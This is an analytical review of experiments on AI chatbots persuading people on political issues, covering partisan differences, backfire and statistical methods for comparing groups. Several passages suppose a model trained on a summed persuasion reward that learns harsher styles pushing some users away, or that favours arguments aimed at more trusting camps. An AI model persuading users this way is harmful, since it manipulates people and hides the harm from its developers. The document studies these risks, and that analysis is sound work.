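Trust in the AI's neutrality may also contribute to party differences. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested this in its ChatGPT experiment on mistaken economic beliefs. Before the conversations, the researchers warned some of the 2,144 American participants that the model was biased against their own party. The strongest warning included a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other party.

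Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. People who saw that warning also wrote and argued more.

The warning worked on both parties. Its effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), and the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference. Republicans who had seen no warning were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them.

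The experiment gave each party an equivalent warning about the other, but politicians don't coordinate in this way. Suppose an AI would move both camps by 10 points, but one party's leaders persuade their supporters that it is biased. If this warning has the same effect as in the experiment, those supporters would move 7.2 points while the other camp still moves 10. A reward that adds up the shifts would then favor arguments aimed at the more trusting camp, even though the two camps were equally responsive before the warning.

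### Extreme opinions and certain ones

It seems natural to expect people with strong opinions to move least. But "strong" can refer to at least four properties of an opinion:

- **Extremity** is how close a rating is to the end of the scale.
- **Certainty** is how sure the person is that the rating is right.
- **Importance** is how much the issue matters to them.
- **Moral conviction** is how far they see it as a question of right and wrong.

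Extreme attitudes are often held with more certainty, but not always. Someone might rate drug legalization 95 after a minute's thought and be easily talked out of it, while someone else might rate it 50 after years of reading and be very sure that the arguments balance.

Lin and colleagues tested whether people with extreme views respond differently to AI persuasion. Their experiment concerned Question 4, a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize some psychedelic drugs. They grouped 501 participants by their starting support for the measure. The AI argued against the views of people at either extreme, while people in between talked to an AI that argued for either a yes or a no vote. Each camp included a control group.

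| Starting position | Participants | What the AI argued | Effect on support for the measure (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 99 | Vote yes | +14.8 |
| Strong supporters | 209 | Vote no | −5.6 |
| In between | 193 | Vote yes or vote no | 22.7 points between the two groups |

Assuming the AI was equally persuasive in both directions, people in the middle moved about 11 points each way. Strong supporters moved half as far, but strong opponents moved at least as far as people in the middle, so the results only partly support the idea that extreme opinions resist change.

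People near 0 and people near 100 both had almost the whole scale to move along, so room to move can't easily explain the difference between them. But the arguments differed, so the opponents may have been less sure of their opinion, or the case for legalization may have been more persuasive. The difference could also be due to chance, because it is 9.3 points with a standard error of about 4.7, which is on the edge of statistical significance.

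With these numbers, a reward for moderating extreme views would disproportionately move opponents of legalization. Strong opponents were about a third of the people at the extremes, but they would account for 56% of the total movement if the AI talked with everyone at both extremes. A developer could truthfully say that both camps had moved toward the middle, but average support for legalization among the two groups would also have risen by about one point.

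Other experiments disagree about whether people who start out opposed move more. In the *Science* study, they moved much further than the average participant. For the two bans, Bai and colleagues found that people who already supported a proposal moved more. A person who started at 80 moved about 3 points further than one who started at 20, despite having less room to move. Bai's participants read one short message by a much older model, while participants in the *Science* study had a conversation. Supporters of an assault-weapons ban are also more likely to be Democrats, so this pattern may reflect the party difference. It didn't appear when people, rather than AI, had written the messages.

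In the experiment on perceived bias, researchers came a little closer to measuring certainty by asking people how much they agreed with the mistaken claim, from "none at all" to "a great deal". Among those who began with strong agreement and saw no warning, 34% ended with no agreement at all or switched to the economists' position, so people who agreed strongly could still change their minds. But agreeing strongly isn't the same as being certain, and people may hold views about trade deficits or rent control more loosely than views about abortion.

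In the Canadian experiment, Lin and colleagues had participants pick the issue that mattered most to them, and the AI talked about that issue. A 10-point gap still opened between the two groups. So conversations about important issues can change candidate preferences, but the experiment doesn't show whether conversations about unimportant issues would have changed them more. It also measured preferences for candidates, and someone can care a great deal about housing without being attached to either party's leader.

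Argyle and colleagues' 2025 experiments covered immigration and political content in schools, topics chosen partly because of moral conviction. Earlier research suggested that liberals hold their views on immigration with more moral conviction and less flexibility than conservatives do, and the researchers expected the reverse on schools. GPT-4 moved people by similar amounts on both topics, about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but these are averages over all participants. Liberals could have moved less on immigration while conservatives moved more. A proper test would measure each person's moral conviction before the conversation and compare people who start from the same position.

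### How much depends on the topic

Topic produces some of the largest differences in these experiments. In the American presidential race, people who talked with AIs advocating for opposing candidates ended 2.9 points apart, compared with about 10 in Canada and Poland. The experiments also used different AI models and instructions, so country may not explain the whole gap. But Americans seem to have had unusually settled preferences. Lin and colleagues' regression, which predicted people's final ratings mostly from their starting ones, explained 94% of the variation in the United States and 79% to 80% in the other two countries.

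The Massachusetts experiment shows how narrow a conversation's effects can be. Among strong opponents of the ballot measure, support for legalizing psychedelics in general rose by 17 points, while support for legalizing drugs in general rose by less than half as much. Among strong supporters, support fell by about 5 points for psychedelics and 4 for drugs in general. Attitudes toward legalizing cannabis didn't change detectably in either group. A developer who trained a model on answers about one drug could therefore substantially change a camp's views on legalizing that drug but barely affect its views on a related one.

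Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, provide the best comparison of topics and directions of persuasion using recent models. In August 2025, they randomly assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two proposals: letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay in-state college tuition, or raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The AI argued for the tuition proposal and against the minimum-wage increase, whatever the participant already thought.

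The researchers mainly measured the share of people who ended on the AI's side. Conversations raised this share by 20.3 percentage points on tuition and 13.6 on the minimum wage. The AI seems to have been about 50% more effective when it argued for the liberal position.

On the full five-point agreement scale, however, the effects were 0.57 and 0.52, a difference of only about 10%. Participants' starting opinions probably explain why the results differ between the two measures. The average participant began at 4.15 out of 5 in favor of the higher minimum wage, so many people could move a whole step against it and still support it. The average on tuition was 2.83, so a similar step would move more people across the midpoint. A reward based on how many people switched sides would therefore favor persuading those who were already close to switching, and a developer might mistake this for a difference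 in how persuadable the camps are.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and four models: Grok 4, which they had used in August, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5. This time the AI always argued against the participant's own view, so different participants heard arguments for and against each proposal. Depending on the model, arguments for the liberal position converted an extra 17% to 26% of its opponents, while arguments for the conservative position converted an extra 8% to 12%.

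This is the widest gap between directions in any of these experiments, and it appeared with every model. But Chen and colleagues are cautious about the cause. The direction depended on what people already believed rather than on random assignment, so the two directions had different audiences. Conservatives may be easier to persuade, the models may argue better for liberal positions, the conservatives on the survey platform may be unusual, or the result may be specific to these two proposals. The results also use the same count of converts, which can exaggerate differences.

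The published standard errors suggest that the topic matters. The researchers combined the results for the two directions into one number per proposal, using a method that gives a larger standard error when the two disagree. The standard error was 0.014 for every model on the minimum wage but ranged from 0.067 to 0.121 on immigration, so the two directions must have been much further apart on immigration. If conservatives were simply easier to persuade, the gap should have been large on both topics.

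### Moderation can still move the average

These differences could still matter if a developer who wants less polarization has the AI always argue against the user's own view. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, the AI did this for everyone who began on either side, and the average participant became more moderate. But although the researchers recruited similar numbers of Republicans and Democrats, many more people began with conservative views than with liberal ones on both topics, so the AI argued against conservative views more often.

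On immigration, the four groups that received a persuasive message contained 592 people who started on the conservative side, 338 on the liberal side and 340 who were neutral. A programming error also sent every neutral person a message in favor of more immigration. If everyone had moved exactly 3 points in the direction of their message, the average opinion would have moved 1.4 points in the liberal direction, with more than half of that shift due to the error. On schools, where the researchers had fixed the error and split neutral people at random, the same calculation gives a net shift of about one point, again in the liberal direction.

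Neither figure depends on a difference in responsiveness. Anyone who reports that the gap between two camps has narrowed should therefore also report how far each camp moved and how many people were in it.

Argyle and colleagues broke their results down by participants' starting views. Some groups responded more than others, but within each group the styles of persuasion worked about equally well. The groups were too small for precise comparisons, with as few as 49 liberals receiving a given style of message on schools.

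People who moderated their positions mostly didn't become more respectful toward those who disagreed with them. Respect increased only when people chatted with the AI about schools, possibly because many of its arguments on that topic were about tolerance. By contrast, the chat assistant in the 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues raised tolerance without changing positions.

### Whether one camp generally moves more

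The table brings together the main results. The scales differ, so the shifts are comparable only within a study.

| Study | The AI argued for | Who | Shift toward the AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US | Harris | Likely Trump voters | 3.9 points of 100 |
| | Trump | Likely Harris voters | 1.5 points of 100 |
| Same study, Canada | Carney | Everyone | 4.6 points of 100 |
| | Poilievre | Everyone | 5.2 points of 100 |
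| Same study, Poland | Either candidate | Everyone | 5.2 points of 100 |
| Same study, Massachusetts | Legalizing psychedelics | Strong opponents | 14.8 points of 100 |
| | Keeping them illegal | Strong supporters | 5.6 points of 100 |
| Bai and colleagues | Smoking and assault-weapons bans | Strong Democrats compared with strong Republicans | 5.2 points of 100 more |
| Chen and colleagues, second experiment | Liberal position | Its opponents | 17 to 26 percentage points more converts |
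| | Conservative position | Its opponents | 8 to 12 percentage points more converts |
| Argyle and colleagues (2025) | The side the participant opposed | Everyone | 2.5 to 4 percentage points |
| Perceived-bias experiment | Economists' consensus | Both parties, no warning | 1.2 points on a 0–4 scale |

Neither party's supporters generally move more than the other's. Republicans moved further in the Harris–Trump experiment, and Democrats moved further in the experiments on bans. The Canadian and Polish experiments found no clear difference between camps.

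The direction of movement is more consistent. In the American experiments where AI argued both sides, it moved opponents further toward the liberal side than toward the conservative side. Differences in accuracy can't fully explain this. Waldron reports that AI arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied. But in Canada and Poland it was about as persuasive as AI arguing for the other side. The pattern also comes from only two American experiments, one with a narrow statistical margin and the other with only two proposals, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

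If a developer rewards an AI for moving people toward a single proposal, most of the reward will probably come from people who initially oppose it, although the experiments on bans are an exception. Which party those people belong to depends on the proposal, so the developer would have to measure each party's shift again whenever the proposal or the model changes.

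## What counts as backfire and how often it is found

After talking with a persuasive AI, some people rate its position lower than they did before. It is natural to say that the argument backfired on them, but "backfire" can mean several things:

- A wrong-way answer is a second rating that is further from the AI's position than the first.
- Individual backfire occurs when the argument leaves a person further from the AI's position than they would have been without it.
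- Group backfire occurs when the argument leaves a group's average further from the AI's position than it would otherwise have been.

Someone's ratings before and after a chat with the AI can show a wrong-way answer, but not what caused the change. Suppose a person goes from 60 to 55 but would have fallen to 50 after a neutral chat. Their answer went the wrong way, even though the AI's argument left it 5 points higher than the neutral chat would have. Researchers can't observe individual backfire, or any other effect on a single person, but they can test for group backfire by comparing a group's average with a control group's.

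### How much individual backfire an average can hide

Suppose 55% of a control group supports a proposal, compared with 60% of the people who talked with an AI that argued for it. The AI raised support by 5 points, but it may also have turned some people against the proposal. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out the smallest and largest share of people whom a treatment could have harmed, given an experiment's results. For a yes-or-no outcome in a single group, the limits are

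$$\max(0,\; s_C - s_T) \;\le\; \text{share turned against} \;\le\; \min(s_C,\; 1 - s_T)$$

where $s_C$ is support in the control group and $s_T$ is support among people who talked with the AI.

The AI could have turned at most 40% of people against the proposal, because only 40% of the group that talked with the AI did not support it afterwards. All of that 40% could have come from the 55% who would have supported the proposal without the conversation. In that case, the AI must also have won over all 45% who would not otherwise have supported it, since 55 − 40 + 45 = 60. At the other extreme, the AI turned nobody against the proposal and won over 5%.

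A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range, but asking participants questions before the conversation can. Suppose half the participants supported the proposal at the start and half didn't. Kallus's method calculates the limits within each half and averages them. The table shows two invented sets of results, both with overall support of 55% in the control group and 60% after the AI conversation.

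| Results | Starting position | Support in control group | Support after AI conversation | Share turned against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supporters | 95% | 97% | 0–3% |
| | Everyone else | 15% | 23% | 0–15% |
| | All participants | 55% | 60% | 0–9% |
| B | Supporters | 95% | 91% | 4–9% |
| | Everyone else | 15% | 29% | 0–15% |
| | All participants | 55% | 60% | 2–12% |

Starting positions cut the upper limit from 40% to 9% in the first case. Nearly all the initial supporters still support the proposal, so few of them can have turned against it. In the second case there is group backfire among the initial supporters, which means that the AI must have turned at least 4% of them against the proposal. An experimenter who looked only at the overall result would see the same 5-point gain in both cases. (These ranges treat the percentages as exact, while a real experiment would add sampling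 error.)

Kallus also extends the method to ratings on a scale, where it can detect backfire in some people even if the group's average rises. Suppose 14% of the people who talked with the AI rate the proposal below 20, but 10% of the control group rate it at 20 or lower. The AI must then have lowered the ratings of at least 4% of people, however much it raised everyone else's.

### Ceilings and drifting answers

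Wrong-way answers are especially common among people who start at the end of a scale. Suppose a candidate's supporters are all equally likely to vote, but whenever a researcher asks how likely they are, nine in ten say 100% and one in ten, at random, says 90%. If the researcher asks twice with no conversation in between, both those who first said 100% and those who first said 90% will average 99% the second time. The first group will seem to have fallen by 1 point and the second to have risen by 9, though nobody's intentions have changed.

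Part of this pattern is a ceiling effect, because people at 100% have no room to move up. The rest is regression to the mean, the drift of extreme answers back toward more typical ones.

The Canadian election experiment by Lin and colleagues produced a similar pattern. After talking with the AI that argued for Mark Carney, his supporters who had started below 100% raised their stated likelihood of voting by 5.44 points, while those who had started at 100% lowered theirs by 1.23 points. The drop is weak evidence of backfire among Carney's most committed voters, because both numbers are before-and-after changes without a control group, and anyone who started at 100% could only stay there or fall. The drop was also not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (q = 0.121).

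The other groups at or near the top of the scale also fell slightly. After talking with the AI on their own side, Pierre Poilievre's supporters dropped by 0.86 points, Rafał Trzaskowski's by 0.16 and Karol Nawrocki's by 0.57, but none of these drops was statistically significant. Random variation alone would produce small drops in all such groups, because their scores have little or no room to rise.

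Comparing people who talked with AIs that argued for opposite candidates avoids most of this problem. Lin and colleagues made this comparison among Americans who had started at 100%. Kamala Harris's supporters ended 0.53 points more likely to vote if they had talked with the AI on their own side rather than the opposing one, and the difference for Donald Trump's supporters was 0.80 points. The same comparison among committed Carney supporters would be a better test of whether the AI discouraged them.

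### The original finding and attempts to repeat it

*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020), a review of the research, describes a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler as the landmark study. Students read a mock news story in which a remark by President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added a correction. Among conservatives, 64% of those who saw the correction agreed that Iraq had possessed the weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not see it.

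This is evidence of group backfire because it compares a group with its own controls. But the experiment included only 33 conservatives, so if about half of them saw the correction, about five people accounted for the whole difference. When the researchers ran a modified version a few months later, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons had existed. Another correction, about whether Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, did appear to backfire among conservatives.

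Much larger experiments did not find the effect. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) reports five experiments with more than 10,100 people, covering 52 issues. These were polarized issues on which backfire seemed most likely, yet no correction backfired. An earlier draft covered 36 issues and found backfire on one of them, Iraq's weapons, according to Poynter (2016). That effect disappeared when the correction was worded more simply.

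The results were also similar across the political spectrum. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that liberals responded clearly to the correction on 85% of the issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. These percentages don't show how far each group moved.

Corrections target beliefs about facts, and someone can accept that Iraq had no such weapons without changing their opinion of the war. Guess and Coppock (2018), *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, is therefore more relevant to a reward for changing attitudes. In three survey experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, they gave people evidence and arguments against their existing views and found no backfire, even under conditions that should have favored it in theory. A later correction notice, *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, lists eight mistakes in the published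 article but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

Nyhan himself now accepts that backfire is uncommon. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he argues that later research and media coverage exaggerated how widely the original finding applied. He describes an emerging consensus that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

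One prominent experiment did find group backfire on political attitudes. In a 2018 study, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from politicians and commentators on the other side. Compared with a control group, Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

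A month of posts from prominent opponents differs from a reasoned conversation about one proposal. The posts may have reminded Republicans which side they were on without giving them much reason to change their minds. But daily chatbot users also get repeated messages, so an experiment with one short conversation could miss a reaction that takes weeks to build.

### Noisy questions can look like backfire

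Many of the positive findings may come from poor measurement. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer found backfire in 37% of results that relied on a single survey question, but in only 8% of results that combined several. A single question is usually less reliable, meaning the same person is more likely to answer it differently the next time. The reviewers also found that backfire linked to people's political views had appeared almost only in subgroups, which varied from study to study: Republicans in one, Republicans with a strong interest in politics in another, and politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin in a third.

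*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation in two experiments with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, then rated them again three weeks later. Some saw a correction after their first rating, while a control group saw none. For each claim, the researchers counted the people whose belief had risen by at least two points.

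In the first experiment, belief rose by this much in 12.65% of cases after a correction, compared with 24.03% of cases in the control group. Without a control group, the increases after a correction could have been mistaken for backfire. Some of the increases in the control group were probably real, since repeating a claim can make it seem truer. The second experiment, which randomly assigned people to the two groups, led to the same conclusion. No claim produced significantly more increases with a correction than without one.

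If the two groups were comparable, the correction caused at most 12.65% of people to report an increase this large, and possibly none. The figure doesn't show how many people the correction misled.

Belief rose after a correction most often for claims that people rated inconsistently. The correlation between a claim's reliability (how consistently people rated it) and how often belief in it rose was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. Such increases were no more common for claims that participants considered important or believed strongly at the start, although they should have been if backfire were mainly a defense of cherished beliefs.

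### Do groups move in parallel?

Alexander Coppock, who co-wrote the study of counter-attitudinal information, argues more broadly in *Persuasion in Parallel* that new information tends to move people on different sides of politics in the direction it supports, and by similar amounts. If support for a proposal starts at 30 among Republicans and 60 among Democrats, a good argument for it might raise support to 33 and 63. The two groups still disagree as much as before, but neither has rejected the argument. Coppock draws on new experiments, replications and reanalyses of older data.

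If this thesis is right, the camps differ little in how they respond to the same arguments, and a reward for attitude change is less likely to favor one of them. But similar movement in most experiments doesn't rule out differences large enough to matter for a reward. If one camp moves 2 points on a 100-point scale and the other moves 4 in the same direction, their opinions would look nearly parallel on a graph, but the second camp would contribute twice as much reward per user. Few experiments have the statistical power to distinguish a difference this small from chance.

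The evidence against group backfire is stronger than the evidence that groups move equally far. In AI conversations, the camps differ mostly in how far they shift, not in which direction. For example, Trump's supporters moved more than Harris's.

Parallel movement might also fail when an argument threatens something people care about deeply. To test this, Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu asked participants about their most important political issue, then used a language model to write arguments against their position. Civil arguments generally didn't make people more extreme, but hostile, insulting ones could harden their attitudes. If that result holds up, tone may affect backfire more than content does.

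### Backfire in conversations with AI

In the AI experiments that measured persuasion by party, no party's average clearly moved away from the position the AI argued for, even where one party responded much less than the other.

One turnout estimate was in the direction of backfire. In Poland, Nawrocki's supporters were 2.04 points less likely to vote after talking with the AI that favored him than after talking with the AI that favored Trzaskowski. The 95% confidence interval runs from −6.07 to 1.99, so the result is compatible with noticeable backfire, no effect or a small benefit.

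*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that backfire may be less rare in conversations about values than in factual corrections. In the study, 336 Americans rated their preferred level of defense spending from 1 to 8 before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for increases or stayed neutral. Both persuasive chatbots had instructions to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it. The study reported that a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for cuts and more than half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases.

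The neutral chatbot provides a control group for checking this:

| Participants | Chatbot | Raised preferred spending | Lowered it | Didn't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 conservatives | Neutral | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| 35 conservatives | Argued for cuts | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| 68 liberals | Neutral | 13% | 13% | 74% |
| 62 liberals | Argued for increases | 37% | 11% | 52% |

The conservatives who resisted, about a third of the group, were 12 people who raised their preferred spending. Nine people did the same with the neutral chatbot, so the apparent backfire is three extra people. If the percentages were exact, Kallus's method would imply that the chatbot caused between 9% and 34% of conservatives to raise their answers. But with 35 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. More conservatives also lowered their answers with this chatbot than with the neutral one,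 so the conversation may simply have prompted more people to reconsider.

The ratings don't support a claim of backfire among liberals, who as a group moved toward the chatbot's position. The 52% who resisted kept the same answer. Only 11% lowered their rating, slightly fewer than with the neutral chatbot, while the share who raised it almost tripled.

Wise and colleagues also looked for backfire in what people wrote, including cases where people kept the same rating but defended it more forcefully after the conversation. An argument can make someone more certain without changing their rating, and a reward computed from ratings would not reflect this. But longer or angrier explanations don't establish that someone became more certain. A better test would be to ask people before and after the conversation how certain they are, and compare the change with the neutral group's.

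Of the 514 people the researchers recruited, 178 didn't complete the study, because of connection errors, too few exchanges with the chatbot or unfinished surveys. If some left because the chatbot annoyed them, the remaining participants would seem easier to persuade than the original group.

### How backfire can disappear in a total

Even rare backfire could matter to a developer who optimizes a summed reward, because losses in a small group can be outweighed by gains elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people talk with a model that argues politely, and each moves 5 points toward its position. The total is 5,000. The model then learns a harsher style that moves 900 people 6.5 points toward its position and pushes the other 100 away by 8. The total rises to 5,050:

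$$900 \times 6.5 - 100 \times 8 = 5{,}050$$

Training would favor the harsher style even though it backfires on one user in ten. The reward subtracts their losses, but the extra 1.5 points from each of the other users outweigh those losses.

Calculating the reward separately for each party might not reveal the problem either. Suppose the two parties have 500 users each and all 100 people who move away belong to one of them. That party's average shift would be 3.6 points, compared with 6.5 for the other. Both averages are positive, so the developer might think the first party's supporters were just harder to persuade.

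A developer who keeps a control group could compare the whole distribution of ratings, as in Kallus's method, to see whether the conversations left more people at the low end of the scale. This would detect backfire only if it was common enough to stand out from the ordinary spread of answers. It would also miss anyone who got so annoyed that they quit before giving a second rating. If the developer computes the reward only from completed surveys, losing those users doesn't lower it.

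## How differences between groups are estimated

To compare how far two camps moved, researchers measure each camp's shift against its own control group and subtract one shift from the other. Statisticians call the result an interaction estimate, because it shows how the effect of a conversation depends on who is having it:

$$\hat{\delta} = (\bar{y}_{A,T} - \bar{y}_{A,C}) - (\bar{y}_{B,T} - \bar{y}_{B,C})$$

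To estimate how much more an AI conversation moves one camp than another, researchers compare each camp's average rating after the conversation with the average in a control group from the same camp. For example, if camp A averages 46 after the conversation and 40 without it, while camp B averages 63 and 61, the shifts are 6 and 2 points. The difference between them, called the interaction estimate, is 4 points. If the AI argued for opposite positions in the two camps, researchers would first count each shift as movement toward the position the AI argued for. The interaction estimate is less certain than either camp's shift because it combines four averages, each with its own random error.

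### Why two p-values aren't enough

Researchers sometimes test each camp's shift separately instead of subtracting one from the other. If the shift is statistically significant in camp A but not in camp B, they conclude that the AI moved A more. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many studies seem to find interactions.

A shift is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, which depends on the number of people studied as well as the size of the shift. Suppose an AI moves both camps by exactly 2 points in a study with 2,000 people from camp A and 200 from camp B. If ratings vary by a typical amount, the shift would usually be significant in A and usually not in B, so B would look unmoved even though the true difference between the camps is zero.

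In the Polish experiment by Lin and colleagues, some supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki started out less than 100% likely to vote. After these people talked with the AI on their own side, their stated likelihood of voting rose by 8.33 points among Trzaskowski's supporters (p = .017) and by 2.36 points among Nawrocki's (p = .387). These results don't establish that the AI mobilized only one camp. The difference between the two rises is 5.97 points, and the published confidence intervals imply a 95% interval for it of about −2.7 to 14.7, which includes zero.

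These are before-and-after changes. Comparing all of each candidate's supporters with those who talked with the opposing AI gives different results, with an effect of 4.40 points among Trzaskowski's supporters and −2.04 among Nawrocki's. The difference is 6.4 points, with an interval of roughly 1.1 to 11.7. This difference, not the pair of p-values, provides some evidence that the camps differed.

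### How many people it takes

In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman derives the sample sizes from standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically misses because of chance. Take $N$ people, half of them in a control group, whose change scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The standard errors are

$$\text{average effect: } \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{difference between two equal camps: } \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

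The standard error of the difference between two camps' effects is twice that of the overall effect. The difference is calculated from four averages, one for the treatment group and one for the control group in each camp. Each average is based on a quarter of the sample, and the variances of all four add up.

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. That requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold for significance, and another 0.84 so that four estimates in five land beyond it. With a standard deviation of 15 points and an effect of 1 point, this gives

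$$N_{\text{average}} = (2.8 \times 2 \times 15)^2 \approx 7{,}000 \qquad\qquad N_{\text{difference}} = (2.8 \times 4 \times 15)^2 \approx 28{,}000$$

A standard deviation of 15 points is realistic. After adjustment for people's starting ratings, the standard errors that Lin and colleagues published imply standard deviations of about 11 points in the United States and 18 in Canada. Detecting a 1-point difference would then take about 14,000 people in the United States and 40,000 in Canada. Unequal camps also increase the sample needed. With a standard deviation of 15, it rises from 28,000 people to 44,000 if one camp makes up 80% of the sample.

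The factor of four applies when the difference between camps is as large as the average effect, for example when one camp moves 30 points and the other 10. Gelman thinks a difference half as large as the average is a more reasonable default, such as shifts of 25 and 15. Detecting that difference takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average. If one camp moves 40 points and the other doesn't move at all, the same sample is enough to detect both the difference and the average. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* sorts interactions into 12 types because the sample a study needs depends on the pattern researchers expect.

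The table shows the smallest true effect that a study of each size would detect 80% of the time, again assuming a standard deviation of 15.

| People in the study | Average effect | Difference between two equal camps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 4,000 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 28,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Many experiments on who changes their mind have between 1,000 and 4,000 participants, so they can reliably detect only large differences between camps. A sizable difference may exist even when they find no clear one. In Canada, Lin and colleagues' estimates imply that the gap between people who met opposing advocates was 2.2 points larger among those leaning toward Pierre Poilievre than among those leaning toward Mark Carney, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to 7.4. The average gap was about 10 points, so the result is compatible both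 with equal responsiveness and with one camp being much more responsive than the other.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. With 2,000 people, an estimated difference must reach about 2.6 points to be significant. If the true difference is 1 point, the study has roughly a 12% chance of a significant result, and any such result will be at least 2.6 times too large. A developer who picked the most striking party difference in the literature would probably overestimate it.

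When a developer has millions of users, chance error almost disappears. Even a difference of a fifth of a point will be statistically significant, so the developer has to decide whether it is large enough to matter. Errors from missing answers or wrong guesses about party don't shrink as the number of users grows.

### Many comparisons

Each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive. If researchers run 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real effects exist, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Splitting participants by party, age and education, for several topics and models, soon produces more than 20 tests. Data Colada parodies a researcher who gets p = .14, then divides participants by their father's age and gets p = .048.

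Researchers can preregister a study by publicly recording which comparisons they will make before they see the data. Readers can then tell a planned test from one chosen because of its result. Lin and colleagues, for example, had planned to analyze each candidate's supporters separately when measuring turnout, because the AI had different instructions for the two groups.

In the published *Peer Review File* for their study, a referee asked for a correction for multiple tests. Lin and colleagues replied that each experiment had only one or two main outcomes, which they had named in advance. In the next round, the referee objected that the supplement contained more than 40 outcome models and still had no correction, and Lin and colleagues added q-values. A q-value estimates what share of results would be false discoveries if researchers accepted every result at least as strong as the one in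 question. The contrast between strong supporters and strong opponents of legalizing psychedelics had p < .05 but q > .05, so Lin and colleagues deleted a sentence about its implications.

For the difference between Harris's and Trump's supporters, the q-value (.022) was instead lower than the p-value (.038). This can happen because the method first estimates how many of the tests had no real effect to detect. When many results are very strong, that estimate is low, and a marginal result can get a q-value below its p-value. Here the strong results probably included the average effects of the conversations, which are little evidence of whether the two camps differ, so the lower q-value is a poor reason to be more confident in the party difference.

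A comparison chosen after the preregistered test can still be sensible if there is a plain reason for it, but otherwise it needs confirmation in new data. In Lin and colleagues' preregistered test, Harris supporters' starting likelihood of voting did not clearly change the AI's effect on their turnout (p = .095). The researchers then separated supporters who had started at 100% from the rest, and found effects of 0.53 points for those at 100% and 5.16 points for the others. This split made sense because people who start at 100% can't go higher.

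### Causal forests

Preregistration has a cost, because researchers can only name the groups they think of. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, proposed causal forests as a way to search for unexpected differences without being fooled by chance. In a randomized persuasion experiment, the procedure works like this:

1. The algorithm draws a random subsample of participants and divides it into two halves.
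2. It uses one half to grow a tree. It tries many yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is over 45, and picks the one that best separates people with large estimated effects from people with small ones. It then divides each resulting group again, until the groups are small.
3. It sorts the other half into the same groups. Within each group, it subtracts the control participants' average rating from the average of those who talked with the AI.
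4. It repeats this for many subsamples. To predict the effect on, say, a 60-year-old who distrusts AI, it finds the group that person would fall into in each tree and averages the estimates.

Wager and Athey call the separation of the two halves "honesty." Without it, a group that stood out only by luck would keep the estimate that made it stand out. But *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) points out that honest forests need large samples, and cites simulations resembling randomized trials in which forests without honesty did better.

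Even an honest forest produces a range of predicted effects when everyone's true effect is the same, because noise spreads the estimates out. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) warns that this spread can overstate differences between people. Researchers can check by building the forest on one part of the data and testing its predictions on the rest. If the people with high predicted effects didn't move further than the others, the forest has probably found noise. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), an experiment on loans, a forest passed this kind of test easily. In a worked example in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019), similar checks suggested that any differences were fairly weak.

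Lin and colleagues built separate forests for Canada and Poland. The Canadian forest covered the condition with standard instructions, which had 766 participants, and used 19 characteristics measured before the conversation. These included age, income, belief in God, everyday use of AI and warmth toward each party. The researchers ranked the characteristics by importance on one part of the data and estimated effects on the rest. General trust in AI ranked first in Canada, and age ranked first in Poland. For each characteristic with above-average importance, they plotted how the effect changed with that characteristic, holding the others at their medians.

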